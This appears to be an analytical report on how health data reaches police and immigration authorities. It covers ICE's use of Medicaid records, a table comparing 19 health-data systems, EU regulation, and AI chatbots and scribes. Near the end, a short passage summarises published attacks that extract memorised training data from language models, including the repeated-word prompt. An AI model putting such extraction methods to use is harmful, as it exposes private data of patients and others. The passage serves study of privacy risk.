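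On 9 April the government admitted that it had improperly shared the Minnesota data, and said ICE had deleted them. *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight* (Adlin, 2026) reported that at a hearing on 30 April the government agreed to stop using the 22 states' data for immigration enforcement until Judge Chhabria clarified his order. Chhabria warned that a government that "cannot be sufficiently careful" could not use the information. In late May, after officials had admitted that the January transfers broke the order, he paused the sharing.

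### The copies that survived deletion

In July 2026, NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* reported from court filings that CMS had accidentally sent ICE the same file of millions of names a second time, while trying to send data from states outside the lawsuit. Alberto Briseno, a section chief at ICE, declared that staff had deleted it and had not used it for law enforcement. A day later, a broader search found that half a dozen ICE users still had copies of the January file.

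Briseno knew of no other copies, but said the searches had shown how hard it was to promise that "every possible variation of the file has been searched for and located". ICE would keep deleting copies as it found them.

ICE had also passed the January file to Palantir. When the states asked how the government had made sure that Palantir and other contractors erased it, they learned that ICE had sent the data in a Microsoft Teams chat and that someone had deleted it from the chat. The government also produced a redacted transcript in which ICE staff seem to ask Palantir to delete the file. Palantir told NPR that it had purged the data on the government's instructions. The filings do not establish that the file was ever in ELITE.

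### What a court order can do after the data have moved

The government may well have been careless rather than defiant, but the order failed in ways that greater goodwill would have only partly fixed.

The judge depended on the people he was restraining to report what they had done. CMS sent the file nine days after the December order, and the states learned of the copies and of Palantir's involvement six months later, from the government's own filings. Neither the states nor the court could inspect ICE's systems, and the patients had no way of knowing that anything had happened.

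Federal lawyers wrote in February and March that the data were not in ICE's enforcement databases, but this assurance does not cover copies in employees' folders or in a chat with a contractor. Deleting a file from a chat also does not remove copies already downloaded, so the transcript is weak evidence that the data were gone.

A ban on use is hard to police because once ICE has loaded an address from Medicaid into a system that also holds addresses from other agencies, an officer who visits that address may not know where it came from, and the resident won't. Detailed logs like Palantir's are worth having because they could preserve the origin of each address, but someone independent would have to read them. The promise to delete covered only what ICE had received since the December order. As the states pointed out, it left out whatever ICE had obtained earlier, and ICE had already loaded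 the June 2025 data into its systems.

CMS's second transfer of the file, in July, points to a simpler problem. A record's protection depended on whether its state had sued, but CMS had built the database to treat all states alike. Whoever prepared the file had to separate the protected records by hand and made a mistake.

An order requiring the agency that holds the data to match names before releasing any records would be easier to obey and to check. If CMS answered only requests about listed people with final deportation orders, and returned only their addresses, one mistake would expose one person instead of millions. This design would reduce accidental disclosures, but it would not stop addresses from being used for a purpose that patients would object to. NHS Digital worked this way in England and still gave the Home Office thousands of addresses.

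### The September 2026 ruling and disputes elsewhere

The December order protected people "lawfully residing" in the country without defining the term. The states wanted it to include everyone with permission to live or work there. In July the government sought data on a much wider group, potentially every immigrant who was not a citizen or permanent resident and had no other permanent status.

Chhabria rejected part of that request on 3 September. Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data* reports that he barred ICE from the data of immigrants with valid visas. He was sceptical about two other groups: people with Temporary Protected Status, which shelters those who cannot safely return to certain countries, and people who arrived as children and are protected by the Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals programme (DACA). "I don't understand the magic of permanently in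 that context," he said, because both groups were in the country lawfully. Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* adds that he was unsure how the order should apply to DACA and told the two sides to agree on its scope.

Other courts have ruled differently on related programmes. Also in September, a federal judge in New York refused to stop HHS from sharing aid recipients' information with DHS and other agencies, because the non-profit groups that sued had not shown that recipients faced irreparable harm (Law360: *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*). In June, a judge temporarily barred Tennessee from reporting hundreds of sick and disabled immigrant children in a state health programme to immigration authorities (ABC News: *Judge blocks Tennessee from reporting sick children to immigration authorities, for now*, 2026).

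Louisiana now requires its agencies to check the citizenship of people who apply for public benefits and report non-citizens to immigration authorities, and Mississippi requires its agencies to share information on request. The Harvard clinic also counted 12 state laws passed in 2025 that strengthened protection for state data. These laws cannot protect data that a state has already sent to CMS, and states must send data to take part in Medicaid.

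### The case for and against sharing

The government's best argument is that non-citizens generally already have to tell DHS where they live, so someone who is in the country unlawfully and has not done so has little claim to keep the address secret. Enforcing immigration law is a legitimate aim, as Chhabria accepted, and Congress entitled DHS by statute to other agencies' records. ICE added that any interest the states had in the old policy merely reflected a scheme that Congress had created and could change.

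The states argued that Congress had also required Medicaid data to be kept confidential and used for running Medicaid, and that patients and hospitals had relied on more than a decade of official promises. They further argued that the government was attaching a new condition to Medicaid money after they had accepted it, which the Constitution restricts. Chhabria was "somewhat skeptical" of that claim and has not ruled on it. He rejected the argument that the agencies should have consulted the public first, since a statute already required the sharing.

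Whatever its legal merits, the government's argument covers only the person whose address ICE wants. It leaves out that person's children, many of whom are citizens, and the hospitals that treat people who come in later and sicker because they were afraid. It also does not justify using records of emergency treatment that people sought while the government was promising not to use those records for enforcement. Limiting the policy to data collected after the announcement would have met this last objection, but neither agency did so.

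Secrecy has also weakened the government's position. The National Health Law Program (2026), an advocacy group, sued in April for records of the arrangement, arguing that the agencies had never disclosed its full scope. The California Department of Health Care Services, which runs Medicaid in the state, told patients that the federal government had not explained how it would carry out the December order. States that do not know whose records ICE has cannot reassure lawful residents.

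### Evidence that people are staying away

In a 2025 survey by KFF and the New York Times, 51% of immigrant adults in the United States were very or somewhat concerned that health officials or providers might share their information with immigration authorities. Overall, 14% said that they or a relative had avoided medical care since January 2025 because of immigration concerns, compared with 48% of those who were probably undocumented. In addition, 11% of all respondents said they had stopped taking part in a government programme for food, housing or health care.

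These figures do not measure the effect of the Medicaid transfers. KFF asked its questions before CMS announced the policy, when ICE was making many more arrests, the government had lifted limits on enforcement at hospitals, and immigrants feared that using benefits would count against an application for permanent residence. The survey suggests a chilling effect from all of this together, and nobody has measured how much of it comes from data sharing.

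State officials and health care providers gave more specific evidence in sworn statements for the lawsuit. They described widespread fear, people leaving Medicaid, and less use of emergency and preventive care, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*. These witnesses worked for the suing states or for providers who stood to lose money, but they were also in the best position to see who had stopped coming, and Chhabria found the evidence strong enough to justify an injunction. Immigrant enrolment in California's programme has also fallen after years of growth, but California closed the programme to new undocumented adults in January 2026, which would have reduced enrolment anyway.

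The people who stay away may not be the ones ICE is looking for. Nationwide, about 5.9 million citizen children enrolled in Medicaid or the related children's insurance programme live with at least one non-citizen. The December order bars CMS from sharing these children's data only if the data came from one of the 22 states that sued. Even in those states, parents must give the family's address to enrol a child, and undocumented parents cannot be sure that ICE will never see it.

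## Which technical and legal choices held

After CMS sent ICE the Medicaid records, a federal judge could not make sure that every copy was gone. Other systems protected their data better, or held data that officials rarely wanted. The table applies the five questions used for the clinic's appointment list to 19 systems and gives the outcome in the last column. A dash marks an answer that is unclear or varies between holders.

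| System | Who holds the data | Who can read them | Law or policy on police and other state use | Kept for | Who learns of an access | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceTogether, Singapore | Phones, then a state server | The government | Any investigation; from 2021, seven kinds of serious crime | 25 days | The phone's owner, not the contacts | One police request, nothing useful |
| Luca, Germany | A company | Venue and health department together | Contact tracing only | Four weeks | Guests whom police contacted | Police got 48 names |
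| Corona-Warn-App, Germany | Phones | Nobody had names | Same law as Luca | About 14 days | The owner of a seized phone | No known police access |
| COVIDSafe, Australia | Phones, then a federal data store | Data store and health staff | Contact tracing only, even against a warrant | 21 days on the phone | Two watchdogs | Agencies picked up some data, with no sign that they read them |
| SafeWA, Western Australia | Health department | Its staff and the cloud host | Open to police orders; barred from June 2021 | At least 11 days | The public, six months later | Police got 1,639 check-ins from one event |
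| Zhengzhou health code | City government | City officials | Other uses forbidden, weakly enforced | – | Depositors, when their codes changed | 1,317 people got red codes |
| Xinjiang check-ups | Health bureaus, then police | Police | Guidelines ordered the transfer | – | Probably few participants | Police use planned from the start; numbers unknown |
| New Jersey newborn cards | State laboratory | Whoever sequences a card | Grand jury subpoena enough until 2024 | 23 years; two since 2024 | A defence lawyer, by chance | Police used cards in five cases |
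| Swedish newborn cards | One hospital | Whoever sequences a card | Medical uses only, but seizure powers remained | No general limit | The public, through the press | Police confirmed a murder suspect |
| GEDmatch | A company | Users see their matches | Opt-in, which a judge overrode | – | Often nobody | Solved cases, but some searches reached opted-out users |
| 23andMe | A company | The company | Company resists until compelled | Until the customer deletes them | Readers of its transparency report | Company says police got nothing |
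| UK Biobank | UK Biobank | Researchers, without names | Policy of refusing without a court order | – | – | No known police access |
| US drug treatment records | Clinics, hospitals, insurers | Their staff | No use against the patient without consent or a special order | – | The clinic, which can object | Number of orders unknown |
| New Hampshire prescriptions | The state | Doctors, pharmacists, state staff | State law required a court order; federal subpoena prevailed | Three years | The programme's manager | DEA won in court |
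| US gender care records | Hospitals and clinics | Their staff | Disclosure allowed under a subpoena | – | The hospital | Courts disagreed |
| Charleston urine tests | Public hospital | Hospital, police and prosecutors | Hospital policy, later ruled unlawful without consent | – | The women, on arrest | Police arrested 30 women |
| English ward cameras | Hospitals | Ward staff | Lawful police requests allowed | No national limit | – | No known police use; complaints about hospitals |
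| NHS patient register, England | NHS England | Its staff | Criminal investigations; since 2018, by policy, serious crime only | – | – | Home Office traced thousands before 2018 |
| Medicaid, US | Federal health agency | The agency and, from July 2025, ICE staff | Basic details allowed; court limits in 22 states | – | The suing states, months later | Millions of records reached ICE |

The outcomes are the least reliable part of the table, because most of these cases became known only when someone exposed them. The Singapore case came out through an MP's question, and the New Jersey case when a defence lawyer noticed where some evidence had come from. If police had quietly obtained names from another system, the table would list it as "no known access". Refusals are undercounted too, because they rarely make the news. Luca's operator often turned police away, but this is known only because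 the company mentioned it. The cases therefore show how safeguards can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

Some systems, like COVIDSafe, also have a clean record partly because police had little use for their data.

### Technical choices

Collecting less data gives the most certain protection. Germany's Corona-Warn-App never recorded names at venue check-in, so police could not get a guest list from it. But another system may collect what the first leaves out. Singapore's TraceTogether did not record locations, but SafeEntry did, and German restaurants that had to take names used Luca or paper. Refusing to give a DNA sample is not enough to protect a person, because police can find them through a son's newborn screening card or a third cousin's ancestry test.

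Matching contacts on the device matters more than storing data there. TraceTogether and COVIDSafe both kept their logs on phones, but a government server could turn any uploaded log into a list of contacts. The Corona-Warn-App's server could not do this because matching took place on the phone. In principle this is the strongest design in the table, though no police force is known to have tested it. It still relied on Apple and Google to implement it without faults, and it protects large groups better than individuals whose phones police have already seized.

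Encryption protects data from everyone but the key holder, so it keeps data from the police only if the key holder would refuse them access. The governments of Singapore and Australia held the keys to their apps. The two apps had similar encryption but very different rules on police access, so any difference in protection came from the law. Splitting a key between two parties, as Luca did, helps only if both have their own reasons to refuse.

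Short retention periods help when officials request data long after it was collected. Police in Western Australia got their order two days after the Motorplex murder, and no contact-tracing system could delete records that fast and still work. But a two-year limit on keeping blood cards would have kept the boy's card from police in New Jersey. Retention limits are therefore most useful for samples and long-lived records, which police may want years later for reasons nobody foresaw. They don't affect copies that police already hold, such as those from Singapore's 2020 murder case.

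Separating patients' identities from the content of their records protects them when officials need only the content. For example, a judge in Philadelphia let an investigation into a hospital's gender care continue without the patients' names. Separation fails when officials are looking for a person, as the Home Office was, because they need only an address. It also fails for DNA, which can identify people by itself.

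### Legal choices

Public promises did little on their own. Ministers in Singapore, the premier of Western Australia and federal agencies in the United States promised to keep health data for health purposes, but none changed the laws that gave other officials access. The American promise did delay the agencies in court for a few months. 23andMe's promise has lasted longer. The company's business depends on customers trusting it with their DNA so, unlike a government department, it has a commercial reason to fight requests for data.

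Agency policies are more specific than promises, but the officials who make them can withdraw them. Examples include New Jersey's directive on blood cards, the Queensland police's instruction to avoid warrants for check-in data and England's 2018 limit on tracing patients. The English limit has lasted eight years without an act of Parliament, but patients cannot easily tell whether officials are following it.

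General privacy laws such as the GDPR and HIPAA mostly failed to prevent state surveillance because they have exceptions for law enforcement. They are more useful against informal requests, which a hospital can refuse. China's law had no exception that covered the Zhengzhou red codes, but China had no independent body to enforce it.

A warrant requirement can be a strong protection because officers must first persuade a judge. New Jersey's police asked for the boy's card because they lacked the evidence for a warrant to take the suspects' DNA. But the protection depends on how much one warrant can cover. In Florida, one judge's warrant let police search all of GEDmatch, including the profiles of more than a million people who had not agreed to police searches. Federal power can also override state requirements, as it did in Oregon and New Hampshire.

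Statutory bars have the best record, although some failed. Western Australia's 2021 Act closed the check-in records to police when nothing else had, and a federal certificate kept the photographs in *Newman* from prosecutors. The German bar on using guest lists failed in Mainz, and Sweden's biobank law did not stop police from seizing a card. Wording and penalties explain much of the difference. The Australian federal law expressly overrode other powers and made misuse a crime. Sweden's law listed permitted uses without mentioning seizure. Germany's bar also overrode police powers, but prosecutors who ignored it faced only a formal objection. The ban in America's Part 2 has the further advantage of binding whoever receives the record next.

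Court orders made after a transfer, as in the Medicaid case, did little. They can prevent further transfers if officials obey them, but they cannot undo an arrest made with an address that ICE already had.

### Timing, refusal and discovery

Legislators can protect data most easily before anyone has a use for them. Australia's federal parliament passed its law within three weeks of COVIDSafe's launch, before any police force had a case that depended on the data. By the time Singapore's parliament debated its bill, the police had used their power to access the data, and ministers could point to the lives that access might save. Western Australia's Act came six months after police had received the names.

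Delay also changes what people can do to protect themselves. In WBHM's *Medicaid can share data with ICE*, Andrew Cohen, a lawyer at Health Law Advocates in Massachusetts, says the federal government probably already has Medicaid enrollees' details. "So remaining on coverage may be no additional risk," he says, though he adds that it may not be safe for everyone. If he is right, many families who leave the programme lose their care without becoming harder to find.

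A legal bar on disclosure also works only if officials are willing to use it. The health department in Mainz had legal grounds to refuse the police but did not use them, whereas Victoria's health department turned down several requests before a specific statute supported its refusals. Willingness alone is not enough either, since New Hampshire officials refused the DEA and their refusal did not hold.

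Breaches must also come to light, and few of these systems had any way to ensure that. The Zhengzhou depositors saw their health codes change, and the police contacted some guests in Mainz directly. In most other cases, the people affected depended on journalists, litigants or an auditor to find out.

In *Tracing app technology*, Afroogh, Esmalian and colleagues (2021) reviewed 97 papers on contact-tracing apps and drew ten ethical principles from earlier guidance. These included making the systems temporary, keeping data to a minimum, having an independent oversight body and not increasing government surveillance. None of the ten was a law binding the police, and in Australia such a law decided the outcome.

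### The European Health Data Space

In February 2025 the European Union adopted a law that tries to settle the permitted and forbidden uses of health data in advance. *Regulation (EU) 2025/327 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) creates the European Health Data Space, a system for sharing medical records between countries and reusing them for research and policy. The regulation covers medical records, insurance claims, genetic data, biobanks and data from medical devices and wellness apps.

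1. A researcher, company or public body applies to a national health data access body and states its purpose.
2. The access body checks the purpose against a closed list, which includes public health, health policy, statistics, teaching and health research.
3. If it grants a permit, it collects the data from hospitals and other holders. It removes the identities or, if the project needs it, replaces them with codes that only the access body or a trusted third party can reverse.
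4. The applicant analyses the data in a secure computing environment and may publish only anonymous results.
5. The access body publishes its decision and the reasons within 30 working days.

Permit holders may not use the data to make decisions that harm a person, to set insurance terms, to decide on job offers or to advertise. They may not try to identify anyone. Breaking these rules can cost a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Patients can opt out of reuse.

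The regulation's list of purposes does not include policing, and the preamble states that courts and other parts of the justice system should not count as users, so a detective cannot apply for a permit. But the preamble also states that existing police powers to obtain health data are "unaffected", so a detective with a valid order can still get data from a hospital. National law will determine whether the detective can also get it from the access body, which will sometimes hold data from many hospitals together with the key for re-identifying patients. If so, the regulation would have given police a new and convenient source of health data.

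The regulation has two smaller gaps. Each country decides whether access bodies can fine public authorities, although several of the worst cases in the table involved public authorities. Its preamble covers only criminal offences, so it is unclear how the regulation affects immigration authorities' powers under national law.

The regulation does more to help patients find out who has accessed their records. They should be able to see who opened their electronic record, when, and which parts, and be notified automatically. Few of the systems in the table offered anything comparable. But if a hospital clerk opened a file and printed it for the police, the log would presumably show the clerk's name, not the detective's.

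None of this has been in force long enough to judge. Most of the regulation applies from 26 March 2027, the rules on reuse from 26 March 2029, and those for genetic data from 26 March 2031.

### When police access is legitimate

Health and genetic data have helped solve terrible crimes, including the murder of Anna Lindh and many cold cases. Consent can also justify access, for example when a patient wants police to see footage of an assault on a ward, but it does not cover other people in the data. Access can also be proportionate. If police want one record to investigate a murder and have tried other methods, the intrusion is small compared with what is at stake.

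Maryland's genealogy law and the US rules on drug treatment records both include a test of this kind and leave the decision to a judge. In Germany, prosecutors in Koblenz weighed the same considerations themselves, although the law did not provide for this. The test is reasonable, but the people who want the data should not apply it.

Porta gives the case for access more weight than most writers on function creep. In interviews with 16 British experts, including epidemiologists, app developers and heads of police data science, Porta found disagreement and frustration over the barriers to data sharing. Some thought the data essential for intervening before harm occurs. Others feared that sharing it would label vulnerable people and widen inequalities. Porta asks whether the real problem is misuse or "missed uses", and cites philosophers who argue that people overvalue privacy when lives are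 at stake. On this view, a decentralised tracing app is a "privacy fortress" that imposes one choice of values on everyone.

That criticism is partly right, since Apple and Google settled a question that elected governments might have answered differently. But a centralised app also imposes a choice, which is harder to reverse because a parliament cannot take back names that police have already read. Claims about missed uses also need evidence, which is strong for DNA and very weak for contact logs. Police in Singapore learned nothing useful from contact logs. Porta's interviewees suggested, as a compromise, giving police only aggregate figures or synthetic data (artificial records with realistic patterns). This might help police plan, but it could not identify a witness or a suspect.

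England's Test and Trace service is a harder case because police used its data to help enforce a health rule. People who tested positive, and their close contacts, had a legal duty to isolate when officially told to. Under an agreement with police chiefs, officers could ask whether a particular person had been told to isolate. A minister, Lord Bethell, told the House of Lords that police would get the person's name, contact details and the date of the instruction, according to Parallel Parliament's *Covid-19* (2020). The health department told Computer Weekly that it shared no test results or health data, but the instruction itself revealed that the person had probably been infected or exposed.

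This is a weaker example of function creep than the Mainz guest list, because the police were enforcing isolation. It could still deter people more from taking a test, since not testing was the easiest way to avoid a fine. Liberty, a civil rights group, called for a complete firewall between health data and policing. medConfidential (2020), which campaigns for patient confidentiality, proposed that police pass reports of rule-breaking to public health officials, who would decide whether to refer a case back. medConfidential's proposal looks better, because the health service could act on a report without opening its records to every officer who asked.

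### What stricter designs cost public health

Technical limits on health data can hamper health workers as much as police. German health departments could not see whom the Corona-Warn-App had warned, and when retention periods are short, doctors as well as police lose access to old newborn screening cards and prescription records.

New South Wales would probably have lost little by giving up a central server, since COVIDSafe added almost nothing to ordinary tracing there. Singapore would probably have lost more, since automatic warnings saved several hours. Neither result shows how a decentralised app would have done in the same place, so it is hard to estimate how much Germany lost by giving up a central server.

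A statutory bar on police use restricts public health work less than not collecting the data does. Australian contact tracers could use everything in COVIDSafe's data store, while police could use almost none of it. The bar disadvantages investigators, and through them victims of crime, in the rare cases where the data would have helped. A later parliament can also repeal the bar while the data still exist, a risk that not collecting the data avoids.

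### How expected access affects willingness to share

For *Apps Against the Spread* (2020), Utz, Becker and colleagues ran a survey experiment in mid-2020 with about 1,000 people each in Germany, the United States and China. Each participant saw ten descriptions of imaginary coronavirus apps, which varied in features such as the app's purpose, the data it collected and who received that data.

Germans and Americans were less willing to use an app when its description named law enforcement as the recipient of the data than when it named no recipient. The effects in the researchers' statistical model were −0.32 in Germany and −0.26 in the United States. A contact-tracing app scored higher than one that only gave information, by 0.38 in Germany and 0.42 in the United States, so police access cancelled most of that advantage. In China the effect of naming law enforcement was close to zero, though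 people there may have been less free to express distrust of the police. Limits on how long data could be kept had little or no effect in any of the three countries.

*COVID-19 Contact Tracing and Privacy* (Simko, Chang and colleagues, 2020) found a similar pattern in small online surveys repeated from April to November 2020. Among people without a tracing app, 63% were likely to install one that protected their data perfectly, but only 27% were likely to install one that shared everyone's location with the government. For contact tracing, 63% were comfortable with their local health department receiving their data, but only 20% were comfortable with local police receiving it and 14% with immigration authorities. Most doubted that their government would delete the data. A judge's supervision made people somewhat more willing, but many commented that they did not trust judges either. The participants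 were mostly young, white Europeans, so the percentages do not represent any country's population.

Both studies asked about hypothetical apps, and people do not always act on what they tell researchers. Few people left TraceTogether after learning that police could use its data, though many needed it to enter public places. *Direct-to-consumer genetic testing* describes American focus groups on ancestry tests in which about a third of participants were likely to let police use their results and a third were unlikely to. Participants' interest in taking a test was much the same before and after the discussion.

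Immigration fears matter more to people who could be deported. KFF (2025) found that the share of probably undocumented adults who had avoided applying for government help with food, housing or health care because of these fears rose from 27% in 2023 to 46% in 2025. But among all immigrants who had skipped or postponed care, 63% cited cost or lack of insurance and 19% cited immigration concerns. Keeping patient data from ICE would therefore remove only one obstacle to care, and not the largest one for most immigrants.

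In *Determinants of Latine Patients' Trust in an Immigrant-Inclusive Health Care Institution*, a study of patients of Latin American origin, 38 of 170 participants had avoided some health-related activity for fear of deportation, but only four had avoided making appointments. These figures may understate how many people avoid care, because the researchers questioned only existing patients and would have missed anyone too frightened to come.

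## What the cases imply for AI systems that handle health data

Most of the records in these cases, such as blood cards and guest lists, existed because someone decided to make them. AI tools also store conversations that nobody used to write down. They can infer an illness from data that don't mention it, and a model trained on patients' records may reproduce parts of them after the hospital has deleted the originals.

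### What health chatbots keep

More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about their health, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Since July 2026, American users have been able to connect their hospital records and Apple Health data so that the chatbot can compare a new test result with old ones.

When a patient connects medical records to ChatGPT Health, the copy loses its HIPAA protection, like any record a patient sends to an app that HIPAA doesn't cover. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?* confirms that HIPAA does not apply to the consumer product, though the company sells hospitals a separate version that supports compliance. OpenAI's own terms are the main protection for the consumer's copy.

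Those terms have already changed. In January 2026 OpenAI promised in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* not to train its models on conversations in the new health section. In July it said that conversations using connected records would stay out of training "regardless of the model-training setting you choose". Under OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, such conversations "may be used to improve our models depending on your ChatGPT settings". The setting is on by default, according to The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026). OpenAI still excludes the synced records themselves, but a conversation about a test result usually repeats the result. This is a mild case of creep because the company announced the change and users can refuse, but the July promise lasted less than four months.

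OpenAI keeps personal chats until the user deletes them and for up to 30 days afterward, or longer if it has banned the account or the law requires it, according to the Daily Herald's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*. If a user disconnects a hospital account, OpenAI deletes the synced records within 30 days, but anything the chatbot has quoted from them stays in the chat. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also erases most chats within 30 days after the user deletes them. In August 2025 it announced that it would keep consumers' chats for up to five years if they allow the chats to be used for training.

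A court can suspend these limits. In May 2025 a magistrate judge hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to retain all ChatGPT users' queries (Lubbe and Epstein, 2025, *Young People Are Using ChatGPT for Therapy*). Until it ended that September, the order applied to deleted chats about health from people who had no part in the lawsuit.

### How the companies answer police

When OpenAI launched its health section, a privacy lawyer complained to The Record that the company had not explained when it would give health data to the police. Its general policy on government requests, in force since 1 January 2026, partly covers this. OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent for the content of chats, and at least a subpoena for other account data (OpenAI, 2026). It may disclose either kind of data without legal process if it believes that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. It notifies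 the user first, unless the law forbids this or the circumstances are exceptional. Police can also ask it to preserve an account's data for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they seek a warrant.

On paper this is stricter than HIPAA, which requires neither a warrant nor notice to the patient. But it is a company policy, like GEDmatch's, and the company can rewrite it.

OpenAI's half-yearly figures show how fast demand is growing.

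| Requests to OpenAI | July–Dec 2024 | July–Dec 2025 | Jan–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the content of chats | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| For other account data | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Emergency requests | 1 | 10 | 28 |

OpenAI supplied data for 10 of the 13 content requests in late 2024 and 62 of the 75 in late 2025, but for only one of the ten emergency requests in late 2025. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, the source for 2026, doesn't give the number of disclosures. Anthropic received far fewer requests in late 2025. It answered both requests for content and seven of the 20 for account data. Neither company reports how many requests concerned health.

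The figures also leave out chats that police read on people's phones. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) identifies 12 court cases over two years that cited chatbot logs. In criminal cases, the logs often came from a phone whose owner had let an officer look through it. Company policies and server encryption don't protect chats obtained this way.

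OpenAI also reports users to the police without being asked. Its software scans chats for signs of danger, and human reviewers report users who seem to pose an imminent and credible risk to others. In May 2026 police in Florida arrested a man after OpenAI told the FBI that he had spent months describing plans to rape and murder his former girlfriend. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. OpenAI would not tell journalists how many users it had reported.

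Failing to report a dangerous user can be worse than reporting a harmless one. OpenAI banned a user's account in June 2025 without alerting the police, and in February 2026 the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised. The case gives the company good reason to report more people, and some of them will be patients describing violent thoughts that they would never act on. A therapist faces the same dilemma, but knows the patient and answers to a professional body.

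### Warrants and privilege

No court has settled whether the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for chat logs. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports that a panel of lawyers thought it should. They argued from *Carpenter* that chats are at least as revealing as location history, and that chatbots are becoming as hard to avoid as phones. The Supreme Court has since decided *Chatrie*, but that case also concerned location data. Best Lawyers considers *United States v. Warshak* (2010) a better precedent, because an appeals court there protected the content of emails held by a provider.

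The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that restricts what providers may disclose, could also require a warrant, but it is unclear whether it covers chatbots. On 3 December 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Victims' families and the provincial government were suing the company, and the judge ordered it to make the killer's chats public, except for the advice on weapons. The killer had told ChatGPT about mental health problems. The judge noted that no one in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest in the chats.

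Courts have mostly considered privilege, the right to keep certain conversations out of evidence, in relation to legal advice. Bradley Heppner, an executive under investigation for fraud, used Claude to prepare his defence, and FBI agents seized the results under a warrant. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) held that they were not privileged because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy warned users that the company might disclose their data to the authorities. Rakoff added that every recognised privilege requires "a trusting human relationship".

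The same reasoning would apply to a patient. Federal courts recognise a privilege for what people tell a licensed psychotherapist, but *Person is Having Convo with an AI* concludes that the privilege does not cover therapy sessions with a chatbot, which has no licence. The paper argues that people who cannot get other mental health care do not really choose to share their secrets with a company.

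Other judges have protected legal research done with chatbots. A federal court in Michigan did so in a case that Dechert describes. A New York state judge quashed a subpoena to OpenAI, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026), and Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) describes a similar ruling by a Texas judge. All three relied on the rule that shields material prepared for a lawsuit, which does not protect someone who asks a chatbot about a miscarriage.

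Altman wants the law to treat conversations with AI like those with a doctor or lawyer. But when OpenAI defended a privacy suit in August 2026, it argued that its user had consented to terms under which prompts "may be disclosed to third parties", according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026).

### AI scribes

An AI scribe records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts the doctor's note. The vendor normally works for the hospital, so in the United States HIPAA binds it as a contractor. Doctors like scribes because they reduce typing.

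Records made by an AI scribe have better legal protection than chatbot conversations, but they are much fuller than the doctor's notes they replace. A doctor might write "discussed alcohol use" where a recording contains the patient's exact words, and perhaps a husband's voice as well. Some vendors delete the audio once the doctor approves the note, and others keep it for weeks so that someone can check for errors. Patients may not know which policy applies to them, or even that a scribe is running. In November 2025 a patient sued Sharp HealthCare, a hospital group in San Diego, alleging that it had recorded his appointment without permission and that his notes falsely stated he had agreed.

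No police request for an AI scribe's audio seems to have become public. But police in New Jersey asked for newborn blood cards because they knew the laboratory kept them, and detectives will soon know that scribes' recordings are kept too.

### Inferring what nobody recorded

Laws and court orders often protect health information by limiting which fields officials may see. The judge in the Medicaid case let ICE see six details and withheld the rest. This protection is weaker when software can infer the withheld information. Even without AI, testosterone prescriptions in a state database point to many transgender men.

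AI models find connections that are much harder to foresee. In January 2026, Stanford-led researchers described SleepFM, a model trained on about 585,000 hours of sleep recordings that could predict the risk of 130 conditions from one night's recording. Given two people, it correctly picked which of them would develop dementia first about 85% of the time. Someone who goes to a sleep clinic about snoring is unlikely to expect the recording to reveal their risk of dementia. Data from outside a clinic can also reveal health conditions. *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records* (Eichstaedt et al., 2018) showed that Facebook posts identified patients with depression about as well as screening questionnaires do.

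Such predictions can be useful to a doctor and still be poor evidence. Suppose a retailer uses a model to find the 200 pregnant women in a group of 10,000. It correctly flags 160 of the pregnant women (80%) and wrongly flags 490 of the other 9,800 (5%), so only about a quarter of the 650 women flagged are pregnant. If an investigator enforcing an abortion ban asked for the women the model had recently stopped flagging, most of the women on the list would probably not have been pregnant when they were flagged.

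Rules that limit how data is used guard against inference better than rules that protect specific data fields. 42 CFR Part 2 protects a drug clinic's records whatever they contain, but it would not stop police from buying a data broker's prediction that someone is addicted.

### Why deleting a record does not remove it from a model

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts its training data well. Most examples have little effect on the weights, but a model can memorise text that is unusual or often repeated. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 600 passages word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including one person's contact details. Nasr and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and it eventually stopped and produced training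 data instead. They extracted more than 10,000 passages with about $200 worth of queries.

Tonekaboni and colleagues tested models trained on hospital records in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025). The models could reveal more about a patient when the attacker already knew more about them. This limits the danger, because someone who already has a dozen of a patient's dated test results has little need for the model, but people with rare conditions are more exposed.

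A hospital can delete a patient's row from a database, but it can't do the same with a trained model, because the patient's influence is spread across the model's weights. Retraining the model without the record is certain to remove that influence, but it is too expensive to do for each request. "Unlearning" methods try to remove it at lower cost, but they may only hide it. In one 2024 study, models retained on average 21% of the knowledge the methods were meant to remove, and 83% after the researchers compressed them, a routine step that makes models cheaper to run.

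Regulators have begun to treat some models as if they contained the data they were trained on. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, decided in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. In 2022 the FTC made the company formerly called Weight Watchers destroy algorithms it had built with data collected illegally from children through a diet app.

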